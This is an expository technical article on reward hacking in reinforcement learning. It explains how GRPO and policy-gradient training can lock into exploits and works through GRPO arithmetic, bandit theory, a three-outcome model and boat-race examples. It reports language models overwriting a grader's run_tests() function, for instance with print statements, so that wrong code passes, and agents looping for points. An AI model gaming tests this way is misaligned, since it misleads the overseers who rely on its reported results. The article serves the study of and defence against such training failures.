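# Reward hacking as an absorbing state of policy optimization

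## How policy optimization works and how a grader can be exploited

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. Game-playing programs learn this way, and so do large language models that solve mathematics problems, write software and hold conversations. Reward hacking is a failure of this method in which scores rise because the model has found a way to get high scores without doing the task.

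A flaw in the scoring does not always cause this failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which ten training runs on mathematics problems used the same fallible judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted, and the other five did not.

### Policies, graders and the two rewards

The policy is the model being trained. Formally, it is a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and in a game it assigns probabilities to the moves available at each moment. A rollout is one attempt at the task, sampled from this distribution. Policy optimization changes the distribution to raise the average reward of its rollouts.

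The grader is whatever assigns the reward. In a game it is usually the score counter. For language models, Gupta and Joshi describe answer checkers, which extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, and execution-based checkers, which run the response, for instance against unit tests (small automatic checks that a given input produces the right output). They also describe language models that judge a response directly. Conversation has no answer key, so developers often grade it with a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, to predict a preference score.

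The grader's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is success at the task the designer intended, and training usually doesn't measure it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*: a stronger check, such as a full test suite, usually exists but is too expensive to run on every rollout. Without such a check, the proxy reward can be high even when the model is doing the task badly. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) plots two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy climbs steeply while accuracy on a held-out test stagnates or fluctuates.

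Graders can reject correct responses and accept incorrect ones. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and some language models used as judges have approved a response that consists of a single colon. Only wrongful acceptance can lead to an exploit, a kind of response that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. The policy must also be able to produce such responses repeatedly, which many grading errors do not allow.

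Even a small gap between the two rewards can shape a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's chat models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, mainly because of a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The case is mild, since an answer with a goblin metaphor can still be right, but it shows that a grader can reward something its designers never considered.

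### Sample, grade, reinforce

Training repeats a loop in which the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the grader scores them, and a parameter update makes the better-scoring rollouts more probable. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the policy generates its own training data. The loop works well when the grader is accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a language model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, using simple rules to check the answers. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

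The algorithm in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many of the experiments on reward hacking in language models also use. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a simplification. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an additional estimate of how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

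A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. Each rollout has a direction in which moving the parameters makes its response more probable. The update adds up these directions, each multiplied by the rollout's advantage, so responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The full objective also clips the update, which limits how much one step can gain by changing a response's probability.

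Suppose that the policy attempts a problem eight times, and that the grader gives 1 to one rollout and 0 to the other seven. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The passing rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. Had four of the eight passed, each pass would have received +1 and each failure −1, so the push on a response depends on how the other rollouts in its group fared. (Implementations differ slightly. Li and colleagues use the unbiased standard deviation, which would turn +2.65 into +2.47.)

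This calculation uses only the rewards. If the one passing rollout is an exploit, its advantage is still +2.65, and the seven rollouts that may have been honest attempts still get −0.38. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. If a response contains some honest reasoning and a trick at the end, training reinforces both. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

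If all eight rollouts get the same reward, each r equals the mean, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations avoid dividing by it, for example by adding a tiny constant.) Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. They calculate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. An exploit that appears in none of the eight rollouts gets no reinforcement from that group. If all eight rollouts are accepted exploits, the group doesn't push the policy in any direction, including back toward honest solving.

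### The KL penalty

Many training set-ups add a second term to the objective. The KL penalty is a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With the penalty, training maximizes

J = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

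where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the current policy π. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. If the reference policy gave a response a very low probability, then a policy that produces it often pays a high cost, and this is equally true of an exploit and of an unusual but correct solution.

How tightly the penalty constrains the policy depends on settings that vary between runs. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. With these settings, the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it can drift over the whole run.

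### Counting exploits

The hack rate is the share of all rollouts that are exploits, and the hacked share is the share of accepted rollouts that are exploits. The two can move in opposite directions, so either one alone could mislead a reader about where the run is going. If 30 of 100 rollouts are correct, 10 are exploits that the grader accepts, and 60 are rejected failures, the hack rate is 10% and the hacked share is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If later in training 60 are correct, 15 are accepted exploits, and 25 are rejected failures, the hack rate has risen to 15% while the hacked share has fallen to 15 out of 75, or 20%.

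The term "reward hacking" has two uses. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) applies it to single rollouts and counts how many in each training step exhibit it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a theoretical study of training on automatic checks, calls one accepted wrong response a "hack" and uses "reward hacking" for a trend in which proxy reward rises while correctness falls. It takes this second usage from an earlier formal definition of when a proxy is hackable. The imaginary run above ends with more exploits than it started with, but it is not reward hacking in the trend sense because correct answers doubled. It would be if the run had continued to 20 correct rollouts and 70 exploits. It is clearest to keep "exploit" for the kind of response and "reward hacking" for training in which exploits raise the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

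### A boat, a chat model and a test function

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes what is probably the best-known exploit in a game, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than an agent could by completing the course in the normal way.

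For a chat model, the grader is often a learned reward model. DeepSeek-AI trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its language models had compared. When the company trained a chat model against this reward model, the reward rose while the chat model's performance on CodeForces, a programming competition site, fell. Programming skill is only an indirect measure of helpfulness, so the result shows that the chat model got worse at something, but not which flaw in the reward model was responsible. DeepSeek-AI responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training. It avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code, on the grounds that large-scale training tends to exploit them.

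Rule-based graders also have loopholes, and researchers have built coding environments with a known loophole to study how models respond to it during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, released one in which a model can overwrite the tests that evaluate its code. Li et al. and Deng et al. both train models in versions of this environment. The tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt names the function the grader will call, `run_tests()`, but does not show its code. A model can therefore define its own `run_tests()` in its response, and the grader will run that version and accept the result.

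The reward is 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for passing the tests. Code that does not compile gets 0, an ordinary wrong solution gets 0.5, and a correct solution gets 3.5. A wrong solution that comes with a test function written to pass also gets 3.5. The exact values matter less than they might seem to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. One reward of 3.5 among seven of 0.5 gives the same advantages (+2.65 and −0.38) as one reward of 1 among seven of 0.

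In this environment, the problem's real test suite remains available, so the researchers can measure the true reward, which training does not use. The two studies count hacks differently, so their hack rates are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues count a response as a hack if the grader accepts it and it fails the real tests. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts at the trick, as well as correct solutions that come with a harmful test function, such as one that would pass a placeholder program that only returns 0. A policy that solves most problems and overwrites the tests anyway would have a low hack rate by the first definition and a high one by the second.

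In CoastRunners, the exploit scores higher than finishing the race, so a policy that maximizes the score will keep the boat circling in the lagoon. But in the LeetCode environment, the exploit and the correct solution earn exactly the same reward. Moya and colleagues point out that for graders that only accept or reject, expected reward depends on the total share of accepted responses, not on how many of them are correct and how many are exploits. A policy that always solves the problem and one that always overwrites the tests would both earn the maximum, so the reward alone does not determine which of them a training run will reach.

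## What it means for an exploit to be an absorbing state of training

If a model trained in the LeetCode environment comes to overwrite the tests every time, it may keep doing so permanently, or it may drift back to solving problems honestly as training continues. In the theory of Markov chains, a state that cannot be left once entered is called absorbing.

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. A state is absorbing if the chain, once in it, stays there with probability 1. For example, a gambler who bets one coin at a time and cannot borrow may go from three coins to two or four. With no coins, the gambler cannot bet again, so having no coins is an absorbing state.

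### The state of a training run

A training run is a Markov chain if its state includes everything the next update depends on. This state includes the policy's parameters and, for many optimizers, running averages of past gradients. If there is a KL penalty, the state also includes the reference policy, since some runs replace it during training. The randomness comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of rollouts.

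Some methods carry still more state. Value-based reinforcement learning trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and derives the agent's behaviour from those estimates. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out that such an agent's behaviour changes only once the critic assigns a higher value to the new behaviour. Two agents can therefore behave identically while one is close to switching to the exploit.

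An exploit is a kind of response rather than a state, and many parameter settings can produce it. Training might enter and never leave the set of states in which exploits dominate the rollouts. An exploit is absorbing in the strict sense if a run that enters this set has no chance of leaving it under the same grader, prompts and algorithm. A developer who repairs the grader starts a different process, and a policy that was stuck under the old one may then leave the set.

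### Four reasons for a flat hack rate

A run whose hack rate has stayed at 95% for several hundred steps could be in one of four situations. In the strictest case, exact absorption, no update the run could make would move the policy out of the hacked set. An attracting endpoint is a weaker condition, in which a single batch may push the policy toward honest solving, but later updates push it back. In a long plateau, training moves the policy away from exploits, but too slowly to notice within an ordinary run. Finally, the exploit may be a passing phase, which the run would leave if it went on a little longer.

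Training ends in hacking if the exploit is exactly absorbing or is an attracting endpoint. It need not end that way if hacking is only a long plateau or a passing phase, but a developer who stops training during either one still gets a model that hacks.

Even a very small problem can have a long plateau. In a bandit, the policy repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and nothing else changes. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses a bandit with three actions, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Standard policy gradient first shifts toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same algorithm converged quickly when the starting probabilities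 of the two best actions were swapped.

The delay comes from the update rule. Each action's parameter changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. The worst action pulls the average below 0.9, so the second-best action earns more than the average and gains. The best action earns even more, but its low probability makes its update smaller. In this example, once the policy almost always chooses the second-best action, the best action gains faster than the second-best only if it is at least four times as probable as the worst.

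Passing phases occur in language models too. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of three and four billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with write access to the test function. For roughly the first ten steps, in many rollouts the models rewrote the tests and still failed, because their own code could not pass the new checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they went back to ordinary solving. Then they began rewriting the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. Anyone who had stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the models had tried hacking and given it up, when in fact the return to honest solving was temporary.

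### Why training stops although no probability reaches zero

Language models and most of the bandit policies in this literature use the softmax function, which turns a list of parameters θ into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so no action ever has probability zero. As *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes, a softmax policy approaches one that always picks the same action only in the limit, as some parameters tend to infinity. A language model applies the softmax at every token, and the probability of a whole response is a product of positive numbers. Some chance of an honest solution therefore always remains, which seems to rule out exact absorption.

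In practice, training can stop much earlier. One reason is that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. If the grader accepts 99% of rollouts, and they are independent, a group of eight has a 92% chance (0.99 to the eighth power) of containing no failure. At 99.9% acceptance, the chance is above 99%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of stall in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers with a grader that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level models reached with an exact grader.

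The other reason is that honest solutions stop appearing in the samples. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million rollouts. If each rollout in such a run had a one in ten million probability of being an honest solution, there would be a 59% chance of never sampling one, and training would then proceed as if the probability were zero.

A rare honest solution can start a recovery only if it earns more reward than the exploits. If one honest solution appears among seven accepted exploits and all eight earn a reward of 1, every advantage is zero. If the exploits earn more, the honest solution gets a negative advantage and becomes even rarer.

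### How sampled training commits to a worse action

Some theoretical work studies when policy-gradient training is certain to converge to the best action, meaning the one with the highest training reward. Here the training reward is the proxy reward, so if an exploit has the highest proxy reward, a convergence guarantee means that training will end in reward hacking. These results give some reason to hope for recovery only when the exploit gets less proxy reward than honest solving.

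The 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues gives the optimistic result. It assumes that every action has its own parameter (the "tabular" setting) and that the algorithm knows the exact gradient, averaged over all actions instead of estimated from samples. Under these assumptions, softmax policy gradient always reaches the best action. After t updates, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

1 / (c² · t)

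where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If that probability never falls below 0.1, the bound is 100/t. If it dips to 0.001, the bound is a million divided by t. In problems with many states, the wait can be exponential or worse, according to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023). These are plateaus, however long.

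When updates rely on sampled actions, a policy can get stuck permanently where exact updates would only make slow progress. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested natural policy gradient on a bandit with two actions, which gave rewards of 1 and 0. The exact version of this algorithm adds a multiple of each action's reward to that action's parameter. The sampled version updates only the action it tried, and divides the reward by that action's probability to make up for the actions it didn't try. The experiment also subtracted a baseline of −1 from every reward, so even the zero-reward action counted as +1, and every sampled action became more probable. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the zero-reward action at three increasing step sizes.

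Chung and colleagues describe the cause as a vicious cycle in which a bad sample makes the policy worse and the worse policy produces more bad samples. They prove that this cycle can continue forever with positive probability, and that the algorithm converges to the best action if every action keeps a large enough chance of being selected at each step.

Mei, Dai and colleagues generalized this idea in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) with a quantity they call the committal rate. An algorithm's committal rate on an action a is roughly the largest exponent α for which 1 − π(a), the probability left for all other actions, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α when the algorithm samples a at every step t. They prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1.

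The threshold of 1 follows from the chance of never sampling anything else. If the other actions have a combined probability of 1/t at step t, then the chance of missing them all from step 2 to step T is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which goes to zero, so sooner or later one of them comes up. If their combined probability is 1/t² instead, the corresponding product never falls below one half. At least half of such runs would never try another action again.

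Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, and Mei and colleagues show that it still reaches the best action when it learns from samples. Sampled natural policy gradient commits exponentially fast, so its committal rate is infinite, and it can settle on any action with positive probability. Such an action is an attracting endpoint in the sense defined above. No step makes escape impossible, but the chance of escape at each step shrinks so quickly that these chances sum to less than 1. Many practical algorithms, including PPO, derive from natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues argue that this is why researchers have to run them with several seeds.

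Later work weakened the pessimistic half of this result. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural policy gradient reaches the best action if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, though their variance remains unbounded.

GRPO also subtracts an average reward, in this case the group's, so a group of equally rewarded exploits leaves the policy unchanged instead of reinforcing the exploit. If an honest solution then appears in a group of eight and earns more than the exploits, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and recovery can begin. The bandit theorems do not establish how often this happens in a language model. Gupta and Joshi consider the field's largest gap to be the lack of a theory of how exploitable errors affect training under group-relative updates.

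### A model with three outcomes

The simplest useful model has one prompt and three outcomes. The policy produces a correct response with probability c, an exploit with probability h, and a failure otherwise. Two variants of this model lead to opposite conclusions.

In the first variant, correct responses and exploits both earn 1 and failures earn 0, as with a grader that only accepts or rejects. The acceptance probability is V = c + h. Each outcome has its own softmax parameter (z_c for correct responses and z_h for exploits), and training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, which researchers call gradient flow. The parameters then move according to

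dz_c/dt = c(1 − V)  and  dz_h/dt = h(1 − V)

Since log(h/c) is equal to z_h − z_c, subtracting the first equation from the second gives

d/dt log(h/c) = (h − c)(1 − V)

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state this equation in *Wrong the Same Way* for any two responses to a prompt that earn the same reward. With N equally weighted prompts, the equation gains a factor of 1/N, which only slows the drift. The sign of the drift depends on h − c, so the more common response gains on the other. The factor 1 − V makes the drift fade as failures disappear.

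Dividing one equation by the other shows that 1/e^(z_h) − 1/e^(z_c) stays constant during training. If a policy starts with c = 0.20 and h = 0.02, and its starting parameters are the logarithms of these probabilities, the constant is 1/0.02 − 1/0.20 = 45. So e^(z_h) can never exceed 1/45, or about 0.022, while e^(z_c) can grow without limit. By the time the grader accepts 99% of responses, e^(z_c) has risen from 0.20 to about 3.73, e^(z_h) has risen only from 0.020 to 0.022, and the hacked share has fallen from 9.1% to about 0.6%.

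Other starting points, all with 78% failures, give very different results:

| Correct at start | Exploit at start | Hacked share at start | Hacked share at 99% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 45.5% | 24% |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 90.9% | 99.4% |

Every row has the same grader and rewards, so only the starting policy determines whether the exploit takes over or nearly vanishes. The second row also shows that a run can stall between these outcomes. Its hacked share would go to zero with unlimited time, but at 99% acceptance almost all groups of eight are silent. Even under the exact gradient, going from 99% to 99.9% acceptance takes several times as long as all the training before it, and the hacked share is still about 12% at that point.

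The outcome also depends on the algorithm. A multiplicative update, such as exact natural policy gradient, multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two responses with the same reward get the same factor, so their ratio never changes. As Li, Pandey and Chen point out, the hacked share in the first row would stay at 9.1%. The hack rate would still rise, from 2% to about 9%, because the policy replaces failures with accepted responses of both kinds.

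In the second variant, the exploit pays more. It always earns 1, while an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time and so earns 0.35 on average. The policy chooses only between the exploit and an honest attempt, and cannot choose whether the attempt succeeds. With multiplicative updates, the log of the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows at a constant rate of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 per unit of training. If honest attempts start out ten times as common as exploits, the lead is gone after

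ln(10) / 0.65 ≈ 3.5 units

A thousandfold lead lasts only three times as long, about 10.6 units. The head start affects when hacking takes over but not where the run ends.

Softmax gradient flow reaches the same endpoint more slowly. The log-ratio grows at a rate of 1.3 · h · (1 − h), which is tiny while exploits are rare. If honest behavior starts out ten times as likely as the exploit, it stays ahead for about 11 units of time, and if it starts out a thousand times as likely, for about 780. The units differ between the two algorithms, so these two times can be compared with each other but not with those of the other algorithm. In the thousandfold case, a run that stopped after 100 units would look honest, although it was on a long plateau before the exploit took over.

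The second variant fixes the success rate of honest attempts at 35%, but training usually raises that rate. Suppose that the shortfall of 0.65 halves every two units. Under multiplicative updates, the exploit then gains a total of 0.65 × 2 / ln(2), or about 1.88, in the log-ratio, which is less than the ln(10), or about 2.30, it needs to catch up. Honest attempts keep a lead of roughly 1.5 to 1. Once they always succeed, both kinds of response earn 1 and the ratio stops changing.

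Both variants are much simpler than a real training run. They have one prompt and no sampling noise, whereas a language model shares its parameters across prompts, so rewarding a response on one prompt can make it more or less common on others.

### The argument that hacking is where training ends

The case for expecting an exploit to become an absorbing state, or at least an attracting endpoint, rests on five premises:

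1. The exploit pays at least as well as honest solving.
2. The grader's error is reproducible, so that the same kind of response earns the reward again and again.
3. The policy finds the exploit, meaning that it samples the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it.
4. Reinforcement feeds on itself. Exploits that earn reward become more common, and so supply more of the reward that drives the next update.
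5. Nothing in the training pulls the policy back toward honest solving.

Some experiments end as the argument predicts. In the settings studied by *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies trained with standard GRPO converge to a high rate of hacking, which the paper calls the "default training outcome". But these settings were chosen for this property, to test a remedy, so the results show that the premises can hold together but not how often they do.

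Moya and colleagues support the last two premises with a theoretical analysis. They show that exploits contribute more to the update as the hacked share grows, other things being equal, and they observe that nothing in training on automatic checks opposes this reinforcement. They also stress that their condition for growth is local. It can hold at one point in a run and fail later, so a growing hacked share doesn't establish where the run will end.

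The three-outcome model shows a gap in the argument. In the first row of the table, the exploit earns the same reward as a correct response, the grader accepts it every time, the policy already produces it in 2% of rollouts, and it carries no penalty. It still nearly disappears, because correct responses also reinforce themselves and were more common at the start. When the rewards are equal, the argument therefore requires a stronger fourth premise, that exploits grow faster than honest solving. When the exploit earns a higher reward, as in the second variant, this premise follows from the rewards for as long as the difference lasts.

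### Telling a delay from a changed endpoint

An intervention that keeps the hack rate low for a whole run may have changed where training would eventually end up, or it may only have postponed hacking until after the last step. Imperfect graders raise the same question. Egashira and colleagues call a run delayed if its true reward lags behind that of a run with a perfect grader but ends up at a similar level, a plateau if its true reward levels off lower, and a collapse if its true reward eventually falls. These labels depend on how long the runs last. Their runs each made a single pass over the training data, so a level that looks final might have changed later.

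The simplest test of whether an exploit is absorbing is to train for longer. If the curves of two runs eventually meet, the difference between them was a delay. A flat curve is good evidence of an endpoint if the policy is still getting substantial updates. If rewards are equal within nearly all groups, more steps add almost no information, and the flat curve shows only that training has stalled. Researchers should therefore report the share of groups with unequal rewards alongside the hack rate. Duration also matters for negative results, such as a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey in which faulty unit tests led to no growth in wrongly accepted programs over 800 steps.

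Many seeds are necessary because runs with identical settings can end with different amounts of hacking. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a small transformer on single-digit multiplication with a grader that accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts. The hacked share, averaged over prompts, started at about 0.13. Of ten seeds, five ended at 0.08 or lower, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. The final mean of 0.16 suggests that training slightly increased hacking, but the median of 0.11 is below the starting share, and neither figure describes the run that ended at 0.56.

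A handful of seeds can miss a rare endpoint. If 5% of runs get stuck, as in the bandit of Chung and colleagues at the smallest step size, five seeds will all avoid it 77% of the time. It takes 59 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing seeds can also help show whether there is more than one endpoint. If every run ends up hacked and only the onset varies, chance affects the timing and there may be a single endpoint. If some runs still have not been hacked after much longer training, there are probably at least two.

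A more direct test would be to restart training from a hacked checkpoint, a saved copy of a policy that already exploits the grader. This is a proposal, not an established protocol. The researcher continues training under the same grader with new seeds and checks whether the hack rate falls. If it doesn't, the researcher can mix honest solutions into the rollouts for a while, stop, and see whether the policy returns to the exploit. If it returns after a large disturbance, it was at an attracting endpoint, and the largest disturbance it returns from measures how strongly that endpoint attracts.

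The same design would separate two kinds of successful intervention. Suppose a penalty keeps a policy honest when applied from the first step, and a researcher then applies it to a hacked checkpoint. If that run also becomes honest, the penalty has changed where training ends. If it stays hacked, both endpoints still exist, and the penalty has only kept the first policy from reaching the hacked one. When restarting from a checkpoint, the researcher should restore the optimizer's running averages along with the parameters, or at least compare runs with and without them. For a value-based agent, the researcher should also restore the critic, which may already assign the exploit a higher value even if the policy looks honest.

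## When the exploit pays more than the task: games and simulated control

The argument that training ends in hacking starts from the premise that the exploit earns at least as much reward as honest solving. This is easiest to check in games and simulations, where researchers know the whole reward function and can often calculate what each behaviour earns. If the exploit earns strictly more, better optimization makes hacking more certain.

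### Why a loop can beat the finish line

OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, but circling the lagoon scored more than finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which policy is best.

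Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. When γ is 1, the shaping rewards cancel around any closed loop, so circling adds nothing to the total. CoastRunners, by contrast, awards points for a target every time it reappears and never takes points back.

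The discount factor also determines whether a small endless reward beats a large final one. Suppose that a loop pays 1 point at every step, starting now, while crossing the finish line pays 50 points once and ends the episode. The loop is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If the boat can cross the line immediately, the two options are equal when 1/(1 − γ) = 50, which gives γ = 0.98. Above that value the loop is better. If the line is 10 steps away, the bonus is worth only 50γ¹⁰, and the preference flips twice:

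| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of finishing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 1.4 | Loop |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 17.4 | Finish |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 36.9 | Finish |
| 0.98 | 50.0 | 40.9 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 45.2 | Loop |

Finishing is better only when γ lies between about 0.79 and 0.974. Below this range, the agent loops because the finish is too far away to matter, and above it, the agent loops because the points never stop. A larger bonus raises the upper threshold but cannot remove it, since the value of the loop grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The discount factor is a setting of the training algorithm, so changing it can affect which policy a run ends with as well as how long the run takes.

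Some environments end episodes after a fixed number of steps instead. With a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, the best policy in this example circles for 90 steps and then finishes, scoring 140 points. It completes every race, so a developer who looked only at the finishing rate would miss the exploit.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reaches a similar result for average reward per step, without discounting. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal that gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives M/20 for the intermediate state, and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and yields 1.05M, or about M/97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state yields M/20 per step, almost five times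 as much, although its true reward of −1 per step is the worst possible. Raising M does not help, because both rates grow in proportion. With these rewards, pursuing the goal yields more proxy reward per step than staying only if the wait averages less than 19 steps. Reward functions learned from human choices are prone to overvaluing intermediate states in this way, because people often choose a state for what they expect to follow from it.

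### A tie in the boat-race gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent receives a reward of 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow and loses 1 for every step. It is supposed to sail laps, but it can also repeatedly step on and off a single arrow cell.

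This loop earns the same reward as the honest route. A lap of the honest route takes 8 steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, while stepping off an arrow cell and back on takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1. Both average half a point per step, or 50 points in a 100-step episode. Both also collect the 3-point reward on every second step, so their returns are equal under any discount factor.

Training can still end in the loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version of the boat race. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both the proxy and true rewards. Afterwards they moved back and forth on one arrow cell, and the two largest models earned a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. The paper calls sailing laps the "globally optimal" policy, but it has almost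 no advantage under the proxy reward, since a larger model that sailed laps without any training on the task earned 24.

The rewards therefore cannot explain why the models chose the loop. Çağatan and Zhao attribute it to exploration, since the models found the loop immediately and never sampled a full lap. The evidence is limited for the largest model, whose run ended before it had fully converged. But the result does not seem specific to language models. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained small networks on the true reward to get well-behaved boat-race policies, because training on the proxy alone led to the exploit.

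### When two rewards disagree about which policy is better

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible for a policy to improve under a proxy while getting worse under the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

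J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises return under the first reward and lowers it under the second. A pair of rewards is unhackable if both rank all policies identically (equivalent rewards) or if one gives every policy the same return (a trivial reward). The main theorem implies that no other unhackable pairs exist over the set of all stochastic policies.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy is the same except that it gives nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this pair of rewards is unhackable. If the robot may act at random, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.5) but lower on the true reward (1 against 1.5) than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time.

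The proof is simplest for policies that can remember what they did earlier. If a non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable, one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A policy with memory can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of these two throughout, and raising the weight on the best one raises both returns. Any other policy π has the same return as the coin-tossing policy at some weight α under the first reward and at some weight β under the second. If α and β differed, the coin-tossing policy with a weight halfway between them would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the rewards are equivalent.

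Skalse and colleagues derive their result for policies that depend only on the current state, using the fact that return is linear in a policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The result holds for any set of policies with volume in policy space, including the set of policies that give every action a positive probability, as softmax policies do, and the set of policies that are close to optimal under the proxy. Non-trivial exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite.

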